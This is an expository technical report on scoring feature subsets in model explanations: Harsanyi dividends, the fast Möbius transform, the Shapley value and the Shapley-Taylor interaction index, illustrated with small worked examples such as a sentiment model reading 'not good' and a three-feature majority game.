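# Harsanyi dividends and the Shapley-Taylor interaction index: how to score subsets of features, and why the number of subsets is a problem

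## Background: treating a prediction as a cooperative game among features

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction on one input among the input's features, such as the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. The model outputs a single number, and an attribution method assigns each feature a share of it. People use these shares to check what a model relies on. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment model whose score depends on words that connote a race, gender or religion, which would suggest a possible bias.

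A list of single-feature scores does not separately show effects that features have only in combination. An interaction index scores groups of features as well. The Harsanyi dividend, which goes back to economist John Harsanyi's work on bargaining and games, assigns one term to every subset of features. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, scores only subsets up to a chosen size, and its scores still add up to the same total. The number of subsets is a problem for both, since n features have 2^n subsets.

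Joint effects are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" together convey praise. Masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative. Single-feature methods give both words positive scores, so a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" by itself as praise. Cases like this have led researchers to extend many attribution methods from single tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes) to pairs and then to larger groups (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

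### Features, coalitions and the value function

A smaller example, with invented numbers, is enough to show all the definitions at work. Suppose a sentiment model reads the text "not good" and outputs −2, where positive numbers mean a favourable review. The set of features is N = {not, good}, so n = 2. A coalition is a subset of N that the analyst keeps while masking the rest, that is, while making the other features count as absent. Two features allow four coalitions:

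| Coalition S | Model's output v(S) |
|---|---|
| ∅ (both words masked) | 0 |
| {not} | −1 |
| {good} | 3 |
| {not, good} | −2 |

The function v that gives the model's output for each coalition is called the value function, or game. The term "game" comes from cooperative game theory, where the members of N are players and v(S) is the payoff that the players in S can obtain by working together. When a prediction is written as a game, rules for dividing a payoff among players can be used to divide the prediction among features.

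The value function has to return a single number, so the analyst must choose which number to use. For sentiment classification, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, which is the model's raw score before conversion into a probability. For a model that writes text, they use the negative log-perplexity of the original answer, which measures how likely that answer remains after masking.

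Masking also needs a convention. Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which sorts 26 explanation methods by how they take features away. Three conventions cover most practice:

- Deletion cuts the feature out and runs the model on what remains, which suits text because a sentence can be of any length.
- A baseline value puts a fixed stand-in where the feature was, such as a zero, a grey pixel, a special mask token or the average of a table column.
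- Averaging over data fills the gap with values from a dataset, runs the model on each filled-in input and takes the mean of the outputs.

The third convention has two versions. The marginal version draws fill-in values without regard to the remaining features, and so can produce inputs unlike anything in the data. The conditional version draws only values that are plausible alongside the remaining features, which avoids the problem but requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the two agree only when the features are independent. Covert and colleagues list rarer options: blurring part of an image, filling it in with a generative model, or training a separate model for each subset of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues used baselines throughout, replacing a word with a vector of zeros and a column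 of housing data with its training average. The choice matters because different ways of setting up the game give very different scores for the same prediction, as Sundararajan and Najmi showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019).

### Marginal contributions and the discrete derivative

The marginal contribution of a feature i to a coalition T that does not contain it is the change in output when i joins:

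Δ_i v(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

In the example, "good" contributes 3 − 0 = 3 to the empty coalition, raising the score, but −2 − (−1) = −1 to the coalition {not}, lowering it.

For two features i and j, both outside T, the corresponding quantity is

Δ_{ij} v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the discrete derivative of the pair at T. With T = ∅, the example gives −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4. Separately, the two words contribute −1 and 3, which add up to 2, but together they move the output from 0 to −2, which is 4 less. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) also describes the discrete derivative as one feature's marginal contribution with the other present minus its marginal contribution with the other absent. The result is the same for either word. "Good" contributes −1 when "not" is present and 3 alone, so the difference is −1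 − 3 = −4. "Not" contributes −5 when "good" is present and −1 alone, so the difference is −5 − (−1) = −4.

The general definition covers any set S and any coalition T that shares no feature with it:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(T ∪ L)

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every subset L of S, including the empty set and S itself. The full set enters with a plus sign, the subsets with one feature fewer enter with a minus, and the signs go on alternating down to T alone. For three features the sum has eight terms. The alternation removes what the smaller parts of S contribute. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, a software package for computing interaction scores, write the same quantity in a form that makes this visible:

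Δ_S v(T) = [v(T ∪ S) − v(T)] − Σ_{∅ ≠ L ⊊ S} Δ_L v(T)

The bracketed term is the effect of adding all of S at once. Subtracting from it the discrete derivative of every non-empty proper subset of S leaves the joint effect of S.

Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive value as synergy, a negative value as redundancy and zero as additive independence, where the joint effect is the sum of the lower-order ones. Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which fix a location only when combined. These labels are useful, but the sign of a joint effect means little without the single contributions. If "good" and "great" each score 3 alone and still score 3 together, their derivative is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, which reflects redundancy. The −4 of "not good" is also negative, but "not" reverses "good" rather than duplicating it. When features push the output down, redundancy produces a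 positive value. For example, two complaints worth −2 each, and −2 together, have a derivative of −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this pattern in a model of house prices. For houses with a below-average predicted price, the single effects were negative and the pair effects positive, probably because the features were correlated.

A value near zero can matter as much as a large one. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network with no detectable interaction there needs fixing. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested recent large language models on questions with and without a negation. In 37–71% of cases the models gave the same answer to both, for instance "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". The researchers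 did not compute subset scores, but a model that ignores "not" in this way would show little or no joint effect between "not" and the rest of the question.

### The Shapley value

"Good" has two marginal contributions in the example, 3 and −1, and an attribution method has to put one number in their place. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, is the average of a feature's marginal contributions over all orders in which the features can be added. Start from the empty coalition, add the features one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change it makes on arrival. Two words have two orders:

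| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −5 | 3 |
| Average | −3 | 1 |

The Shapley values are −3 for "not" and 1 for "good". In general, with n! possible orders π, and with P standing for the features that come before i in π,

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Many orders put the same features ahead of i, and grouping them gives a sum over coalitions:

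φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n−|S|−1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weight in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order.

What sets this average apart from others is a theorem of Shapley's: it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every game.

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). In the example, −3 + 1 = −2.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal scores.
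- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The scores for the average of two models are therefore the average of the two models' scores, provided the masking is the same.
- Dummy: a feature whose marginal contribution is zero for every coalition receives a score of zero.

Shapley's own list had three axioms, with the dummy condition folded into efficiency, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets out.

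How much the theorem justifies is open to dispute. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) object that the axioms govern only how one aggregates the values v(S), and that no aggregation can repair a badly chosen v. They also point out that efficiency does not require a uniform average, since any probability distribution over the orders yields scores with the correct sum. In the example, if "not" comes first with probability p, the average credit is 3 − 4p for "good" and −5 + 4p for "not", which add up to −2 for any p. The score of "good" can therefore lie anywhere between −1 and 3, a range whose width, 4, is the size of the pair's discrete derivative. The Shapley value sets p to one half and so gives each word half of the joint effect, which makes the scores 3 − 2 = 1 for "good" and −1 − 2 = −3 for "not".

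### What single-feature scores leave out

After "not", the word "good" lowers the prediction, even though its score of 1 is slightly positive. Masking "good" in this sentence raises the output from −2 to −1. The score is an average of a strong positive effect and a weaker negative one, and nobody can recover the two effects from the average.

A second model scores "not" as −3 and "good" as 1 in any context, so its outputs for the same four coalitions are 0, −3, 1 and −2. Its prediction for "not good" is again −2 and the Shapley values are again −3 and 1, so the two models have identical explanations. But the second model only adds up word scores and does not handle negation. Given "good" alone, it outputs 1, while the first model outputs 3. The pair's discrete derivative distinguishes the models, since it is −4 for the first and −2 + 3 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the second.

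Sarpong and Commey's own example is an even purer case, a model that multiplies two inputs. Both inputs equal 1, and both have a baseline of 0. Neither has any effect without the other, yet each has a Shapley value of one half, as it would if it had contributed a half by itself.

The Shapley value loses more detail as the input gets longer. "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words and so 64 coalitions, and it compresses their 64 outputs into six scores. Some compression is unavoidable if a person is to read the result, but an interaction index lets the analyst keep more of the detail by scoring pairs, triples or larger subsets.

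### One prediction or a whole dataset

Scores of this kind explain a single prediction, such as a model's output for one review, patient or loan application, and researchers call such explanations local. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across an entire dataset. Dhamdhere and colleagues classify their own index as local and most of the literature on interactions in statistics and machine learning as global. Analysis of variance, for instance, can measure how much of the variation in an outcome two variables account for jointly.

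The same mathematics applies to both problems, which makes them easy to confuse. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines local and global games side by side. In the local game, v(S) is the model's output for one input when only the features in S are present. In one of the global games, v(S) is the variance of that output across the data, and in another it is the negative of the model's average loss. Discrete derivatives and Shapley values exist for all three games, but they measure different things in each.

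An interaction can be large for individual inputs but small when averaged over a dataset. For example, "not" lowers the score of "good" and may well raise the score of "bad", so the average signed joint effect over many reviews could be near zero even if the model handles every negation correctly. The variance of these effects would show the interaction, but not its direction in any particular review. The rest of this report covers the local task of assigning scores to subsets of features for one input and its prediction.

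## Computing Harsanyi dividends

In the "not good" example, the single effects of −1 and 3 and the joint effect of −4 add up to the prediction of −2. Harsanyi dividends extend this accounting to any number of features. Every subset T has a dividend a(T), and the model's output on a coalition S is the sum of the dividends of all the subsets inside S:

v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} a(T)

### From bargaining to model explanation

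Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959 and developed them in a 1963 paper on bargaining among any number of people. *The grand dividends value* (Besner, 2022) describes the model behind them. Harsanyi called each coalition a syndicate, and a player can belong to several at once. Each syndicate guarantees its members a payment on top of what their other syndicates pay them. In Besner's example, two companies that hold patents can earn 1 and 4 separately and 9 by pooling their patents. The pair's dividend is therefore 9 − 1 − 4 = 4, the amount their syndicate can pay out beyond what they already have.

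The algebra is older than the bargaining story. In 1953 Shapley built every game out of unanimity games. The unanimity game u_T pays 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise, so the equation above also says

v = Σ_T a(T) · u_T

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits Shapley with showing that the unanimity games form a basis, so every game is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Harsanyi interpreted the weights as payments. In combinatorics, the step from v to a is called a Möbius transform. Möbius inversion recovers individual terms from their running totals, and v(S) is the running total of a over the subsets of S. The method comes from number theory, and Gian-Carlo Rota generalised it to subsets and other partially ordered collections in 1964.

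For a machine-learning model, a unanimity game is an AND that contributes only if all its features are present. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "sit down and take it easy", where "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". The dividend of these three words is the amount their joint presence adds to the network's output, and masking any one of them removes this contribution.

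Game theorists set v(∅) = 0, but a model rarely outputs exactly zero on a fully masked input. The analyst can either keep a separate term a(∅) = v(∅) or subtract v(∅) from every output beforehand, as Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) do in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. The dividends of all nonempty subsets are the same either way.

### Recursion and alternating sum

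The recursive method follows Harsanyi's story. Take the output on S and subtract everything that the smaller subsets already account for:

a(S) = v(S) − Σ_{T ⊊ S} a(T)

The calculation starts with a(∅) = v(∅) and goes on to single features, pairs, triples and so on. The other method works directly from the model's outputs:

a(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

This is the discrete derivative of S at the empty coalition, Δ_S v(∅). The dividend of "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress" therefore needs only four model evaluations: with neither word, with each word alone and with both, while the other four words stay masked throughout. A dividend describes how features combine when the rest of the input is absent. In a fuller context T their joint effect is

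Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} a(S ∪ L)

so it also includes the dividends of larger sets that reach into T.

The majority game on three features shows both methods. Let v(S) = 1 when at least two features are present and 0 otherwise. By recursion, each single feature has dividend 0, and each pair has dividend 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The triple's output is 1 and the dividends of the three pairs sum to 3, so the triple's dividend is 1 − 3 = −2. The alternating sum over the outputs of the triple, the pairs, the single features and the empty set is also 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2.

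### Why there is exactly one decomposition

The proof works upwards by size. For the empty set the defining equation is v(∅) = a(∅), which leaves no choice. Now take any S and suppose that the equations for its proper subsets have already fixed their dividends. In

v(S) = a(S) + Σ_{T ⊊ S} a(T)

a(S) is then the only unknown, and exactly one value solves the equation. Continuing up to N produces a complete set of dividends. A rival set would have to agree with it at every step, so there is no rival.

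This shows that the recursion works. For the alternating sum, insert its formula into Σ_{T ⊆ S} a(T) and collect everything that multiplies v(L) for one fixed L. The contributions come from the sets T that contain L and lie inside S, each with the sign (−1)^{|T|−|L|}. If L = S, there is one such set and v(S) appears once. If L lacks m of the features in S, there are C(m, j) ways to add j of them back, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. The coefficient of v(L) is then

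Σ_j C(m, j) (−1)^j = (1 − 1)^m = 0

Everything except v(S) cancels. The alternating sum therefore satisfies the defining equation, and only one set of numbers does.

This argument holds for any v, which limits what the result can show about a neural network. Ren, Li and colleagues call an explanation using all 2^n dividends faithful because it matches the network's output on all 2^n masked versions of the input. But the dividends of a table of 2^n random numbers match that table just as exactly. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, concede that the dividends might be only a mathematical transformation of the output. They look for other evidence that a network has learned the patterns, for example by checking whether only a few dividends are large and whether the same ones recur across inputs and networks.

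### The fast Möbius transform

The alternating sum for a set S has 2^|S| terms. The sums for all subsets of the n features have 3^n terms in total, and many of them repeat the same arithmetic. The fast Möbius transform avoids this repetition. It starts with a table of the outputs v(S) for all 2^n coalitions and makes one pass for each feature. The pass for feature i updates the entry of every coalition S that contains i by subtracting the current entry for S without i. After the last pass, the table contains the dividends.

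For the majority game, the passes for A, B and C give:

| Coalition | v | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {B, C} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the last row, the pass for A subtracts 1, the entry of {B, C}. The pass for B subtracts the entry of {A, C}, and the pass for C subtracts the entry of {A, B}.

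The method works because each pass computes the difference one feature makes. After the passes for A and B, the entry for {A, B, C} is the joint effect of A and B with C present, which is −1. The pass for C subtracts their joint effect with C absent, which is 1. Li and Zhang list this step as a property of the dividend, stating that the dividend of S ∪ {i} equals the dividend of S when i is always present minus its dividend when i is always absent. The passes give the same result in any order.

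Each feature is in half of the coalitions, so each pass takes 2^(n−1) subtractions and the whole transform takes n · 2^(n−1). That is 12 subtractions for three features and 5,120 for ten, compared with 59,049 terms in the separate alternating sums for ten features. For 20 features, the transform takes about 10.5 million subtractions, while the separate sums would have about 3.5 billion terms. A computer finishes those subtractions almost at once, but the transform still needs a table of 2^20 model evaluations, just over a million. At a hundredth of a second each, they take about three hours.

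### What a negative dividend means

The triple in the majority game has a dividend of −2, even though adding a feature never lowers the output. The output is 1 with any two features and stays at 1 with all three. The triple's dividend is negative because the three pairs each have a dividend of 1, and their sum of 3 must be reduced to match the output of 1.

The triple's dividend is also the change in the joint effect of A and B when C is added. Without C, A and B are each useless alone but form a majority together, so their joint effect is 1. With C present, either one completes a majority and the other then adds nothing, so their joint effect is −1. The change from 1 to −1 gives a dividend of −2. A negative dividend for three features thus means that a pair's joint effect is lower when the third feature is present.

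Dehez gives a general condition for a triple's dividend to be negative. If we subtract from each coalition's value the values of its members alone, the triple's dividend is negative exactly when the values of its three pairs add up to more than the value of the triple. In the majority game, the pairs add up to 3 and the triple's value is 1. Dehez also notes that any game is the difference between two games whose dividends are all non-negative. The majority game is a game worth 1 for each pair present, minus a game worth 2 when all three features are present.

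The size of a dividend can also mislead. The majority game requires only that any two of the three features be present, but the triple has the largest dividend in absolute value. Someone who ranks the dividends this way may wrongly conclude that the model relies mainly on a three-way pattern.

A negative dividend can also result from the choice of output. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, trace some negative interactions to saturation, where an output approaches its ceiling. One of their examples contains the term 10 · σ(7x₁ + 6x₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each feature alone raises this term from 5 to almost 10, and adding the other has almost no effect, so the pair's dividend is about −5. For the sum inside the sigmoid, the single dividends are 7 and 6 and the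 pair's dividend is 0. The interaction comes entirely from the sigmoid, so an analyst who reports dividends should state whether v is a raw score or a probability.

### The Shapley value as an equal division of dividends

Dividends offer a short route to the Shapley value, which *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) sketches. Consider the unanimity game u_T. A feature outside T never changes the payoff, so by the dummy axiom it scores 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same, and by efficiency their scores sum to 1. Each member therefore scores 1/|T|. Since every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, linearity gives

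φ_i = Σ_{S ∋ i} a(S) / |S|

The rule splits each dividend equally among the features that produce it. The four axioms determine every step, so no other rule can satisfy them all.

The formula agrees with the earlier definition by random orders. In u_T, the whole payoff comes when the last member of T joins. Each member is equally likely to be last in a random order, so the members share the payoff equally. In the majority game, each feature belongs to two pairs and one triple, so it scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

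### Other ways to divide

Equal division follows from the symmetry axiom, but an analyst with reason to treat features differently can divide the dividends unequally. The Harsanyi set contains every allocation that splits each dividend among the features in its subset, using non-negative shares that add up to 1. According to Dehez, Valery Vasil'ev studied this set in Russian papers of 1975 and 1978, and Hammer, Peled and Sorensen discovered it independently in 1977. Every allocation in the set is efficient because each dividend is distributed in full. If the shares are fixed in advance, the linearity and dummy axioms also hold, but symmetry may fail.

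The Harsanyi set can be very wide. In the majority game, feature A can receive both of its pair dividends and none of the triple's, for a score of 2, or none of the pair dividends and all of the triple's, for a score of −2. Averaging A's marginal contribution over orders, with any probabilities, gives a score between 0 and 1, because the marginal contribution is always 0 or 1. Membership in the Harsanyi set is therefore a weak guarantee. It ensures that the scores are efficient, but it allows a score of −2 for a feature that never lowers the output, which is hard to defend.

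Weighted Shapley values, which Shapley considered in 1953, give each feature a fixed positive weight and split each subset's dividend among its features in proportion to their weights. Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968 that raising a player's weight can lower their payoff, which Dehez attributes to negative dividends. For example, if "good" has three times the weight of "not", it receives three quarters of the pair's −4 instead of half, and its score falls from 1 to 0.

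Il Idrissi and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal to choose the probabilities of the orders according to a known causal structure. If a cause always enters before its effect, the effect receives their whole pair dividend because it is the later of the two to arrive. The same researchers note that equal probabilities maximise entropy, which makes them a natural default when there is no reason to prefer one order to another. They also suggest deriving the shares from optimal transport, a theory of how to move quantities as efficiently as possible, but knew of no attempt to do so.

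The shares can also depend on the game. In *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) set them in proportion to what each player can achieve alone. The resulting value is not linear, and it requires stand-alone values of the same sign, which model features often lack. In "not good" the stand-alone values are −1 and 3, so the proportional shares would be −1/2 and 3/2. "Not" would then score 1 and "good" −3, both opposite in sign to their stand-alone values.

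Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, divide each dividend according to how it builds up as the features change from an input to a counterfactual, a changed input for which the model gives the desired result. Their example is a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history, whose score improves when both change. If the joint effect appears only once the account exists, they argue, the account should get more than half. Their method breaks each feature's change into small steps, treats the steps as players and computes Shapley values for them. With one step per feature, this divides the dividend equally. With many small steps, a joint effect x₁x₂² that grows from 0 to 1 gives one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. On a German credit dataset the method changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases, and on a heart-disease dataset it reversed the sign of cholesterol's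 score. Belahcen and Mussard call the equal-division score a sign error, which assumes that the route between the two inputs should affect the scores. The method also adds little for words, which are either present or absent. When a feature has no valid halfway point, the method mixes the outputs at the two ends. If every feature in a set is like this, the joint effect grows as a simple product and the shares are equal again.

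Chang and colleagues go further and abandon efficiency. They rewrite the Shapley value as a feature's stand-alone effect plus a weighted sum of its pairwise joint effects in all contexts, and then set the negative joint effects to zero. Their motivating example is

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

with every x equal to 0 or 1. Feature 8 can supply 7 and feature 4 only 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Chang and colleagues find this counterintuitive, and their rule gives 7 and 4 instead. The Shapley values do have a justification, however. Removing feature 8 from the full input costs only 1, since features 5 to 7 still supply 6, while removing feature 4 costs 3. The new scores also add up to 32 for an output of 11. Applied to "not good", the rule deletes the joint effect of −4 and leaves −1 and 3, so the negation disappears from the explanation. Chang and colleagues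 themselves caution that discarding negative effects can mislead where a fall in the output is meaningful.

The rules give "not good" the following scores:

| Rule | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division (Shapley value) | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Weighted, "good" counting three times as much | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| "Good" always last | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Proportional to stand-alone values | 1 | −3 | −2 |
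| Positive joint effects only (Chang and colleagues) | −1 | 3 | 2 |

All five rules start from the same three dividends, −1, 3 and −4. A reader who has the dividends can see the reversal without knowing which rule the analyst preferred.

Besner proposes a different dividend, the "grand dividend", which is a coalition's value minus the sum of the values of its subcoalitions with exactly one member fewer. This suits patents, which several partnerships can use at once, but it would be a poor choice for explaining models. If a model adds 1 for each of three features, the features do not interact and the Harsanyi dividend of the triple is 0, but its grand dividend is 3 − (2 + 2 + 2) = −3.

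### An OR needs many terms

Because each dividend stands for an AND, a simple rule of another kind can have a very long list of dividends. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of m features is present and 0 otherwise. Let x_i be 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent. The output is 0 only if every feature is absent, so

v = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ⋯ (1 − x_m)

Multiplying this out gives one product for every non-empty subset S, with coefficient (−1)^{|S|+1}. This coefficient is the dividend of S, so all 2^m − 1 non-empty subsets have a non-zero dividend, which is 1 for odd sizes and −1 for even sizes. With three features, the dividends sum to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. With ten features, there are 1,023 dividends for a rule that a person could state in one sentence, and ranking them by magnitude can't shorten the list because their magnitudes are all equal.

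Real models plausibly contain such rules. For example, a sentiment classifier may label a review positive if it contains any one of several words of praise.

One remedy is to add OR terms to the explanation. An OR of present features is 1 minus an AND of absent ones, so swapping "present" and "absent" turns the 1,023 terms into a constant and a single term. Li and Zhang treat OR interactions as a special case of AND interactions in this sense, and extract both kinds to obtain shorter lists. However, the list is no longer unique. With AND and OR terms for every subset, there are roughly twice as many unknowns as outputs, so many lists reproduce the same table. The analyst needs another criterion to choose among them, such as preferring the shortest.

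### Noise grows with the size of the subset

Model outputs often contain some random error. If masking fills the gaps with values drawn from a dataset, v(S) is an average over a limited number of draws and changes slightly when the calculation is repeated. Suppose each output has an independent error with variance σ². The dividend a(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, and independent variances add up regardless of sign, so

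Var[a(S)] = 2^|S| · σ²

The standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 with every feature added to the set. For a pair it is 2σ, and for ten features it is √1,024 · σ = 32σ. If a sentiment score is accurate to about 0.1, a ten-feature dividend has an error of about 3.2, which is larger than the effect of "good" on its own. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error, but bringing it back down to 0.1 would require evaluating each of the 1,024 coalitions 1,024 times, or more than a million model evaluations.

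How much noise builds up in a dividend depends on whether the errors in the outputs are independent. An error that shifts every output by the same amount cancels out of every dividend except a(∅). Using the same fill-in values for all coalitions makes the errors more alike, so part of the noise may cancel. Fourier coefficients, another way to decompose v, average over all 2^n outputs, so independent noise shrinks instead of growing. A fixed baseline with a deterministic model removes random error, but small irregularities in the model's response to unusual masked inputs can still accumulate. If each output is off by at most ε, a ten-feature dividend can be off by as much as 1,024ε.

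Adding up the dividends does not reveal noise in them, because dividends computed from noisy outputs sum exactly to those same outputs, even when most of the large high-order terms are noise. A better test is to repeat the calculation with fresh fill-in values and see which dividends stay about the same.

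## Computing the Shapley-Taylor interaction index

A full list of dividends for ten features has 1,023 entries, and the entries for the largest subsets are the noisiest. The Shapley-Taylor index shortens the list by setting a largest subset size, k, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call the order of explanation. The index scores each subset of fewer than k features by its dividend and divides the remaining dividends among the subsets of exactly k features, so the scores still add up to v(N) − v(∅). With k = 2, ten features have 55 scores, 10 for single features and 45 for pairs.

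### Averaging over random orders

For a subset S with fewer than k features, the score is the discrete derivative at the empty coalition, Δ_S v(∅), which is the dividend a(S). For a subset with exactly k features, the calculation has four steps:

1. Put all n features in a random order.
2. Find the coalition T of features that come before every member of S.
3. Compute the discrete derivative Δ_S v(T).
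4. Do this for every possible order and take the average.

The majority game on features A, B and C outputs 1 when at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. The three features have six possible orders. For k = 2, the score of the pair {A, B} is its average joint effect over these orders. In two of them C comes before both A and B, so T = {C} and the joint effect is −1. In the other four T is empty and the joint effect is 1. The pair's score is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3, and the other two pairs have the same score. Each single feature scores 0, because the output is still 0 when only one feature is present. The scores add up to 3 × 1/3 = 1, the model's output on the full input.

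### The closed form

Many orders lead to the same T, and grouping them gives a formula for subsets of size k:

I_k(S) = (k/n) Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T) / C(n−1, |T|)

Here I_k(S) is the score of S at order of explanation k. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove the formula through the dividends and an integral, but counting orders is quicker. For T to be exactly the set of features ahead of S, the members of T must fill the first |T| places, which they can do in |T|! ways. One of the k members of S must come next. The other n − |T| − 1 features can follow in any order. The probability of T is therefore

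|T|! · k · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! = (k/n) / C(n−1, |T|)

For the pair {A, B} in the majority game, the formula gives (2/3) · (1/1 − 1/2) = 1/3, as before.

Only the scores of size k need this sum over contexts. With k = 2, the single-feature scores take n + 1 model evaluations, one for the fully masked input and one for each feature alone. The exact pair scores require the model's output on all 2^n coalitions. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) computes the index efficiently for models in tensor-train form, a chain of small linked arrays. It also shows that the same task is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

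### Where each dividend goes

The unanimity game u_T, where T has at least k features, has value 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Features arrive in a random order. A subset S of k members of T has a joint effect of 1 if all the other members of T arrive before any member of S, because the value then depends on the whole of S joining. Otherwise its joint effect is 0. In any order, only the last k members of T to arrive meet this condition. Each of the C(|T|, k) subsets of that size is equally likely to be last, so each scores 1/C(|T|, k). A subset with a feature from outside T scores 0, because that feature never changes the output.

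Every game is a sum of unanimity games weighted by its dividends, so the scores in general are

I_k(S) = a(S) if |S| < k

I_k(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T) / C(|T|, k) if |S| = k

With k = 2, the dividend of a triple is split equally among its three pairs, and the dividend of a set of five is split equally among its ten pairs. In the majority game, each pair keeps its own dividend of 1 and receives a third of the triple's −2, which again gives 1/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call this kind of rule top-distributing, because it divides the dividend of every set larger than k among that set's subsets of size k. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) derives the index by extending Harsanyi's division of dividends among individuals to groups.

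The dividend form shows what information the index loses when k is small. Suppose "take", "it" and "easy" contribute 3 to a model's output when all three are present and nothing otherwise. With k = 2, each pair of words scores 1. A second model that adds 1 for each pair present, with no three-way effect, gets the same scores. But if one word is missing, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. To distinguish the models by their scores, an analyst has to raise k to 3.

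### From the Shapley value to the full list of dividends

At k = 1 no non-empty subset is smaller than k, and C(|T|, 1) = |T|, so every dividend splits equally among its members. That is the Shapley value. At k = n the only subset of size n is N itself, which receives a(N)/C(n, n) = a(N), and every smaller subset keeps its own dividend. The index at k = n is therefore the complete list of dividends. The majority game passes through all the stages:

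| k | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | no score | no score | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | no score | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A pair's score rises from 1/3 to 1 between the second row and the third, although the model is the same. Scores for subsets of size k, the largest size scored, depend on the choice of k. If two explanations use different values of k, their scores for subsets whose size is the smaller value are not comparable. Anyone who publishes such scores should state k next to them.

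### Five axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues characterise the index by five axioms. Four of them extend the axioms of the Shapley value from single features to subsets:

- Linearity: as for the Shapley value, but applied to the score of every subset.
- Dummy: if a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, it scores that contribution by itself, and every larger subset containing it scores 0.
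- Symmetry: renaming the features renames the scores and changes nothing else.
- Efficiency: the scores of all non-empty subsets with at most k features sum to v(N) − v(∅).

The fifth is new. It concerns interaction functions, which output a constant c when all of a set T is present and 0 otherwise.

- Interaction distribution: for an interaction function on T, every proper subset S of T with fewer than k features scores 0.

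The fifth axiom must be about proper subsets of T. The dummy axiom already gives a score of 0 to any subset that contains a feature outside T, so a fifth axiom about those subsets would add nothing, and the uniqueness proof would fail.

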